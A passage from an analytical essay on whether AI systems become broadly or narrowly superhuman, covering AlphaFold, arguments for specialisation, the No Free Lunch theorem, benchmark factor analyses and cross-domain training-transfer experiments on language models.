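Superhuman skill at Go is of little use to anyone who doesn't play, but protein structure prediction has far more uses. Silver and Hassabis suggested that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might apply to protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later largely solved the prediction of single-protein structures, but with a different kind of training.

Predicting a protein's structure has no equivalent of winning a game, so AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already found. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 different proteins had known structures, each of which took months or years to determine. Even at six months each, that would be 50,000 years of laboratory work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also stresses that AlphaFold was built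 on decades of experiments.

AlphaFold's network receives a protein's sequence of amino acids along with similar sequences from related proteins. The related sequences help because two positions that tend to change together over evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. The network keeps a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids and updates it repeatedly. Its design favours geometrically consistent answers. For example, if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network converts the table into three-dimensional positions, and the program feeds its answer back through the network to refine it. Training compares the predicted positions of the atoms with the experimental ones.

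AlphaFold also learned from some of its own output. Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. This considerably improved accuracy. As in self-play, the system produced its own training data, but the filter was the network's confidence rather than the rules of Go.

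In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a blind test in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8. AlphaFold could therefore calculate what had taken a laboratory months to find, which matters because biologists know billions of protein sequences.

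### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI research should aim for such specialists instead of general intelligence. They say Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. People seem general to themselves, they argue, because evolution made them good at the tasks that matter to them and because they cannot see their own blind spots.

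Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument on limited resources. An organism with traits suited to many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, and a model that uses capacity and computing power on unrelated tasks has less left for each. Training on several tasks can also lower performance, an effect called negative transfer, because the tasks compete for the same parts of a network or push its weights in opposite directions. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help one another, so how often each effect occurs has to be measured.

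Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, turn the resource argument into a formula. If *R* is a model's reliability within its fields, *C* is the range of fields it covers and *B* is its computing budget, they conjecture that

*R* × *C* ≤ *f*(*B*)

where *f* grows with the budget. At the limit, covering twice as many fields would halve the achievable reliability. Their related claim that a specialist's advantage grows with the number of fields its rival covers assumes that the fields are fairly independent. Physics and engineering clearly aren't, since a model that learns calculus for one can use it in the other. Their own example is a small model that does nothing but analyse loaded beams. All of its outputs had a valid structure, and it predicted its test text almost perfectly. That is evidence of reliability, but the model learned from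 the output of an existing solver, so it isn't evidence that narrowness takes a system beyond what engineers can already calculate.

Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument from planning, which means choosing a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. If a planner describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible situations (2^30). With 100 facts there are about 10^30. In the worst case, such problems quickly become intractable, but an agent that deals with only a few environments and goals can use their structure to avoid most of the work.

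This shows that nobody should expect a method that plans efficiently in every possible environment. It is weaker evidence against a system that plans well in every field people care about, because such a system doesn't need to consider all fields at once. When it schedules trains, it can ignore chemistry, as a specialist would. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case results don't make planning impossible in practice.

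Their AlphaFold example has a similar problem. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a protein specialist at proteins, unless it specialised internally, for example by sending each problem to a dedicated part of the network. Some large language models already route their inputs this way. This exception is large, because a single system with enough superb modules would be wide as well as tall, much like the Tall Phalanx. Their argument is mainly about how to build a capable system, and bears less on which capability profiles are possible.

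Even their goal requires breadth. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. Such a system would be closer to the general AlphaZero algorithm than to the chess program it produced. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new, and they expect fast learning to require general knowledge of the world.

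### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns procedures that search for a good solution by trying possibilities one at a time, without repeating any. All such procedures perform equally well on average across every possible problem, when each problem has equal weight.

A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order we open the boxes in, the first contains a 1 in exactly half of them, and no clever rule can improve on this because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. Now suppose that the numbers never decrease from left to right. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain, and the order matters a great deal:

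| Arrangements | Order of opening | Found in the first box | Found within two | Found within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Any | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| The four that never decrease | Left to right | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The four that never decrease | Right to left | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Real problems tend to have regularities: nearby points tend to have similar values, effects follow causes, and a few physical laws apply everywhere. A procedure that uses such regularities can outperform its rivals in many fields at once, though it will do worse on patternless problems that nobody wants to solve. AlphaZero's success at three games with one algorithm is a modest example.

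The theorem also implies that a specialist has no advantage over a generalist when performance is averaged over all possible problems. By that measure, a search procedure designed for proteins does no better than random search. It outperforms random search on proteins because it suits them. Whether one system can suit proteins and many other subjects depends on what those subjects have in common and how much the system can learn.

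Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. An approach that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so one that concentrates on a finite set will do better. This is a restatement of the resource argument. It works against definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable, which are one of their targets. But the number of human fields is finite, and energy spent on one can benefit another. The theorem supports their more basic point that no learner improves without assumptions about the problems it will meet, but not the conclusion that those assumptions must be confined to one field.

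### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's position in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they argued that LeCun's position confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. No finite system could do that. Hassabis called the brain general in the sense that, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

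Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The fraction is certainly tiny. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 answers to fill in, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, or about 10^308. Nearly all of these are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn. Failing to master them hardly matters, so the count is little guide to how general a mind is on problems worth solving. On the other hand, Hassabis's claim depends heavily on the phrase "enough time". A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out AlphaZero's calculations by hand and play chess at its level, but no one would call that person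 a strong player. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about what a mind could do in principle and the other about what it can do within practical limits. Wide and tall superintelligence concern what a system can do within practical limits, and a system could cover every human field within those limits without being universal.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialisation is compatible with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that methods which scale with computing power tend to outperform methods based on human knowledge of a domain. They agree, but distinguish human knowledge of a domain from a system's concentration on it. As computing power grows, they expect designers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on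 proteins. AlphaGo's history fits this distinction well, since each new version used less human knowledge of the game and was stronger, yet every trained program played only one game. AlphaFold fits less well because its designers built physical and biological knowledge into the network. And if a broad model has far more data and computing power than any specialist, concentration may not make up the difference.

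### How much room is there above the best humans?

In noughts and crosses, any careful adult can play perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't do better. Other fields have ceilings too, though usually higher ones. Chess experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a program that never loses can improve little except by beating weaker opponents more often.

Protein structure prediction may have reached a ceiling of this kind. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that accuracy for single proteins barely changed between the 2022 and 2024 rounds of CASP. They think that for most proteins, the predictions already agree with experiments as well as experimental uncertainty allows. The best predictions are sometimes good enough to help experimenters correct small errors in their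 structures. Predictions for complexes of several proteins still seem to have room for improvement.

Many important fields involve predicting the future, where the limit on performance may be lower. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) discusses the objection that small uncertainties grow quickly in complex systems. If the error in a forecast doubled every three days, for example, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 30 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Greater intelligence can't supply the missing measurements. Sotala also describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

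Even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. In his later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock identified "superforecasters", whose predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise in most of the questions. They did well partly by considering many ways an event could come about, and Sotala thinks machines could go further. According to research he cites, people's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. A machine could track thousands and revise the simulation when a forecast failed.

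He also argues that it would be a coincidence if the human level were the highest useful one. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, but they don't determine when more intelligence stops being useful. The human range shows no obvious sign of such a point. In a long study of talented young people, 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% by ability later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a one-in-10,000 group, 19% did. Patents are a narrow measure, and the study only compares people with each other, but it counts against the idea that more intelligence has already stopped helping at the top of the human range.

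The limits of expertise in a field can also change. Weather forecasting relied mainly on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and instruments. A system that went far beyond humans in one field might do so partly by finding signals that people didn't know to look for. It would still face uncertainty, as the best poker player does. That player loses many hands, but better decisions raise the chance of winning, which adds up to a large gain over enough hands.

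### Could people understand the results?

People can often understand superhuman work. Starting from random play, AlphaZero discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often. Players can follow its games even where they wouldn't have found the moves, and grandmasters have learned some of its concepts. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised professionals, but they could study it as a new style of play.

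People can learn ideas that they could not have invented. Nobody in 1600 could have designed a nuclear reactor, but a bright student from that time could probably have understood one after years of teaching. Work that people can understand can still give its owner an overwhelming advantage, like the one a modern army would have over an army from 1600.

Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess endgame with only a few pieces, and some of the forced wins take 50 moves or more. Many of the moves in these wins follow no principle that anyone has found. We know they are right because a computer has checked all the alternatives. If the best medicines or machines were like this, a superintelligence might give us designs that worked for no reason a person could grasp.

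But these endgame tables come from exhaustive search, and greater intelligence doesn't much reduce the computation this takes. There are far too many possible medicines to check them all, and if the best ones followed no pattern, a superintelligence couldn't find them. Without exhaustive search, a machine could find a result beyond human understanding only if the result depended on real patterns that were too numerous or intricate for a person to hold in mind. AlphaFold may be a mild case. Biologists can compare its predicted structures with experiments, but they can't follow the millions of calculations that produced each one.

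### Fields with cheap and expensive feedback

Human experts, like machines, need feedback to improve. Sotala reports a survey of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which chess masters, test pilots, weather forecasters and livestock judges performed well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out.

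The fields where experts perform worst may have the most room for improvement, but they often lack the feedback that a tall system would need to improve. Sotala thinks a machine could master fields such as mathematics and software security largely without interacting with the outside world, whereas physics would probably need new experiments.

A system without fast feedback can learn from problems people have already solved, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, if there are enough of them. Experimenters have solved far fewer structures for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complex shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in 2024 deep learning was still no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures, and that both did very poorly when there was no similar known structure to copy. They think the shortage of solved structures is probably the main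 reason.

Clinical trials would slow a system's learning as well as the testing of its ideas. AlphaZero adjusted its network 700,000 times. A system that needed the result of a five-year clinical trial before each adjustment could make only ten in 50 years. It could run many trials at once and learn more from each round, but it couldn't use the results of one round to design the next until the patients had been followed up. Its best option might be to build an accurate simulation of the disease, but it would need trials to check the simulation's accuracy.

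In some fields, experts disagree and no later event can settle the matter. Two competent judges may disagree about the right sentence for a crime, and two historians about the causes of a war. If the reward in such a field comes from human ratings, it depends on what the raters can recognise. A legal argument far better than any lawyer's would get no extra reward if the raters couldn't see why it was better, and they might give a high reward to one that was merely persuasive.

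## Do breadth and depth rise together in current AI models?

AI companies test their language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on others too. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can't improve one skill without raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are independent and each takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies work on all of them.

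In a deep world, a language model could not become tall in one field without also improving in the others, so wide and tall models would tend to become alike. In a contingent world, a developer could build either kind, and building a model that is both wide and tall would take about as many resources as developing all its skills separately.

We can't tell from benchmark scores whether AI models improve across fields because of one general ability or because of separate training in each field. Suppose a company releases three models over three years, and they score 40, 60 and 80 on tests of mathematics, law and programming alike. Each model may have had more of a single ability than the last. Or the company may have hired mathematicians, lawyers and programmers to write training problems, and increased all three budgets every year. Either explanation would fit the same scores. To separate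 them, someone would have to train a model on mathematics alone and see whether its law score changed.

Researchers have run experiments of that kind, but on fairly small models. The evidence on the leading models is mostly correlational.

### How closely do benchmark scores agree?

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, chosen so that at least five models had been tested on both benchmarks in every pair. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, 0.68 for two in different categories, and 0.73 across all pairs. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

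Comparing models released years apart inflates these figures. Children's height and vocabulary both increase between the ages of two and twelve, so they correlate strongly even though neither depends on the other. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will tend to correlate for this reason, and that benchmarks covering only recent models might produce different rankings.

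The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single score. It assumes that a model with ability *C* will on average score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known results, so the index can compare models that took different tests. The scale itself is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

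Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. Stockfish can't get a score because it can't answer written questions. The index and the correlations therefore describe systems that developers mostly intended to be general, and leave out the clearest examples of tall systems.

### One factor or several?

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how well a single scale can summarise many scores. Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its mathematics score on one axis and its coding score on the other. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and PCA calculates how much of the total variation lies along it. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.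 With 30 benchmarks the graph has 30 axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

If *k* tests, all put on a common scale, correlate with one another at the same positive level *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance with two tests, 60% with five and 52% with thirty, so we should be careful when comparing percentages from analyses with different numbers of tests.

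In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to an overall average. The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long piece of work such as operating a computer, and negative weight to visual tests and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. The five lowest were all OpenAI's.

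Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, Epoch AI filled gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models, which could make the scores look more alike than they are.

A similar split was still visible in 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. These differences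 are real, but a three-point gap is small compared with the 36 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tries to remove the effect of time. The title refers to *g*, the general intelligence that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, but it accounted for 90% among 19 language models with scores on all five of Krakauer's main benchmarks. Krakauer then subtracted the score expected from each model's release date. The remainders still had an average correlation of 0.71, so by the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%, of their variation.

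Models that are ahead of others from the same period on one test tend to be ahead on other tests too, and general improvement over the years explains only part of this pattern. This is evidence for the deep world, but it isn't decisive, because a company with more money or better engineers could lead on every test even if each skill took separate work.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to separate depth of search from breadth of recall, which is close to the distinction between tall and wide.

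That would be an important result, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four points span at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. One unusual model could also change the result. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

The paper's other evidence of hidden specialisation is also weaker than it seems. After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a mathematical result of removing a component that weights five tests about equally. The remainders add up to roughly zero, so when one is high, the others have to be low on average. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is about −1/4 for any set of models. The two correlations that stayed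 clearly positive are more informative. One was between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the other was between school arithmetic and writing short programs.

Larger samples haven't settled how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions and interpreted the result as three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense about procedures, and resistance to popular misconceptions. Each factor drew mostly on questions from a different benchmark, so the factors may partly reflect the style of those benchmarks. Earlier analyses also disagreed, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language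 model evaluations* (2026). One from 2023 identified three factors across 29 models, and one from 2024 found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation.

Even if scores are perfectly correlated across models, a model can be much better at some things than others. If three successive models score 70, 80 and 90 in science and 10, 15 and 20 on puzzles, the correlation is exactly 1 and a single component explains all the variation, but each model is still far better at science. Testing whether breadth and depth rise together in the sense that matters for superintelligence requires comparing models with people.

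### Adding people to the scale

Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do no better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. Because no single number can represent both patterns, researchers extended the Epoch index from one ability to four in September 2026 and added nine levels of human performance, from the average person to a committee of experts.

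In the extended version, every test-taker has four abilities and every benchmark gives each of them a weight. A weighted sum of the abilities then replaces *C* in the curve, which starts at the score a guesser would get. A model with a great strength can therefore make up for a weakness, as a student might rescue an essay on physics with good mathematics. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

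| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About equal to a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract or visual puzzles | Above the average person, below experts |
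| Older question answering | Reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the leading models |

The best AI models have a large lead over experts on science tests. On a test of hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. On the hardest set of GPQA questions, the best model scored 95%, experts 81%, and skilled people from outside the field 22%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. But these tests mainly reward recall across a whole subject, and an organic chemist may have forgotten most of inorganic chemistry. The scores therefore show that the models have broad knowledge, but are much weaker evidence that any model knows chemistry more deeply than the best chemist.

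The data behind this four-part profile are sparse. The average test-taker has scores on only 6% of the benchmarks, or about six, and many different sets of abilities fit those scores equally well. *SkillEval* (2026) describes this as a known problem with models that estimate several abilities at once. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that a new release in a family of models has probably improved on the last.

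Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, with the leading models still below the average person at puzzles but about to overtake every human level at agentic work. The science result hardly changed. The four-part version was also much better than a single scale at predicting scores the researchers had held back. This is good evidence that one number is too few, but it doesn't show that these four parts are the right ones.

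The puzzle result may already be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released after the data ended, reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC puzzle set, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The ARC score removes one of the clearest gaps in the profile, but we can't tell from it how the gap closed. General ability could have risen until the puzzles became easy, or OpenAI could have put a lot of work into puzzles of this type.

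Epoch AI proposes a cleaner test, which is to find a benchmark that measures an unusual skill, make sure no developer has trained for it, and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills count as unusual.

### Training in one field and testing in others

An experiment avoids the problem of separate budgets, because the researcher controls what the model practises. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues used two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained separate copies of each version by reinforcement learning, each on 3,000 problems from one of six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables.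 They trained another copy of each version on all 18,000 problems, then tested every copy in all six fields.

The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training came from another field, but it improved very little at logic, program prediction and table reading without direct training. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Training on almost any kind of reasoning could therefore bring out abilities the model already had in those fields, whereas it had to learn the other skills more or less from scratch. Transfer was also weaker on hard tests than on easy ones within the same field.

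The copy trained on all the fields matched or beat the specialists in their own fields. It trained on as many problems from each field as the specialist did, which shows that training on the other fields didn't interfere much. But it trained on six times as many problems in total, so the result doesn't show that a model can gain breadth without extra training.

Training for depth in mathematics did weaken some of a model's programming ability. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a difficult school competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, while its score on a harder coding test barely changed.

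Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found larger conflicts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, alone and in pairs. These are its average scores in each field:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
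| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1% | 74.9% | 55.2% |

Mathematics training more than doubled the puzzle score but slightly reduced the coding score. Training on puzzles alone raised the coding score, but adding puzzles to the mathematics training reduced it by more than 20 points. Training on all three fields gave the best overall average and kept the coding score from falling, but the puzzle score was 12 points lower than that of the model trained only on puzzles.

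Training only on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, did the most damage to the model. Its coding score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. Another result makes it doubtful that the model forgot how to program. After training on competition mathematics, its HumanEval score rose from 70% to 82%, while its score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, fell from 65% to 39%. A model that was losing the ability to program should have got worse at both.

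Some of the change may be in how the model presents its answers. When Li and colleagues changed only the template, the standard wording around each question, the score of one model they had trained on puzzles dropped from 73.2% to 1.8% on a mathematics test. A version of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to follow instructions also lost much less coding ability from mathematics training, at most seven points. A large part of both the good and bad transfer in these experiments could therefore come from learning or unlearning a format.

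In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one kind of problem can make it much better at others. Their software generates endless problems of more than 100 types and checks the answers automatically. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic problems, such as sorting and searching, raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, even though a model trained on games had reached only 3% on an unfamiliar game. The losses were small, with drops of about two points on ARC-style puzzles.

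All three experiments relied heavily on Qwen2.5, which may be an unusual model. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the training rewards were random or wrong. If nearly any training brings out Qwen's mathematical ability, improvement in algebra after practice on algorithms doesn't prove that the model transferred a skill. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on their generated mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics benchmark, while Llama 3.2, a Meta model of about the same size, gained 1.1.

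### Later experiments

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, repeated the comparison with the newer Qwen3 models, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and using software tools, and compared them with single models that covered all five. Here are some results for the larger model, with a test of instruction following in the last column:

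| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 19.0% | 14.6% | 25.9% |
| Specialist in the field of the test | 39.2% | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| One model trained on all five fields | 45.7% | 47.2% | 37.9% |

The generalist beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics by 6.5 and 7.3 points. Training in mathematics, science or coding also improved performance in the other two, and the mathematics specialist improved at science almost as much as the science specialist did. Instruction following and tool use had little connection with the other fields, and the generalist was worse at following instructions than the specialist trained for it.

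Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models could solve problems that had been out of reach, as a tall system would have to. Given 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the generalists solved no more of them than the untrained model did. So breadth had made correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve. This may depend on the field. Cheng and colleagues found that their training did extend the range on a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining.

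Skills can also transfer mainly in one direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training on answers that a verifier could check helped much less with open-ended tasks. A tall system's skill in fields with good verifiers may therefore not spread to fields without them.

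None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the leading models are probably far larger. For large models, the best evidence is how developers train them. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), frontier companies often train a separate specialist model for each field and then combine the specialists, partly because the fields interfere with one another when a single model trains on them all. This is roughly how developers would behave in a contingent world.

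*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, describes a way to merge mathematics and coding specialists, both based on the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, without further training. The merged model kept most of what each specialist had gained and had a higher average score across the two fields than either. Beating the specialists' averages is easy, since each had trained in only one of the fields, but the result shows that one network of that size can hold both skills.

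### Do specialists beat generalists?

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could reason about real experiments using images and text. Its 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and its four science specialists averaged 25.0%. On its own, this gap is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation, because the models also differed in size, age and budget. Scores can vary widely even among general-purpose models. On 300 astronomy questions in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), they ranged from 0.10 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to 0.67 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

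A fairer comparison uses models of the same size and origin. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version of it that had extra medical training. The medical version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. An examination of its internal components suggested that it relied too much on the parts that respond to jargon, and that the extra training had not reorganised its knowledge.

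Specialist models do better when the task is narrow and their training closely matches it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) trained small models to identify relationships between people and things mentioned in a text. Models specialized in general-purpose texts scored 0.772, and models specialized in literary texts scored 0.789. A single model trained on both scored 0.753 and 0.763, so covering both kinds of text lowered its scores by about 0.02 and 0.03.

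Cheng and colleagues' full-scale models show a much larger tradeoff. They compared their 32-billion-parameter generalist with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, starting from the same version of Qwen2.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 and the generalist 34.9%. On a set of logic puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the generalist 45.2%. The mathematics model also did better at science but worse at coding. The two models differed in the data and amount of training, so the comparison isn't tightly controlled, but they developed recognisably tall and wide profiles from the same starting point.

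Every specialist here began as a general language model, so the comparisons test whether it helps to specialize a broad model after pretraining. Usually it doesn't help much outside a narrow task. The comparisons don't show how a general model would perform against a purpose-built system such as AlphaFold.

### Jagged and strange intelligence

Jaggedness means large differences in one system's ability between tasks that people find about equally hard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as jagged because he considers it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps are harder to describe now that simple mistakes and invented facts no longer account for them.

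Epoch AI found similar gaps when it gave models some of its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% on the marking scheme. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch index, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Yet Astra had a nearly perfect score on mathematics problems that very few people can solve. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests.

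Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have this kind of "strange" profile, in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of people. They argue that IQ tests are useful for people because, in humans, skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities. These abilities need not go together in a machine with a different structure and history.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel support this with research on programs that classify images. A change too small for a person to notice can make these programs mistake one object for another, which critics took as proof that the programs understood nothing. Later experiments indicated that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they lack general intelligence. On their view, a single absurd failure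 or brilliant result is poor evidence about a system's broad ability.

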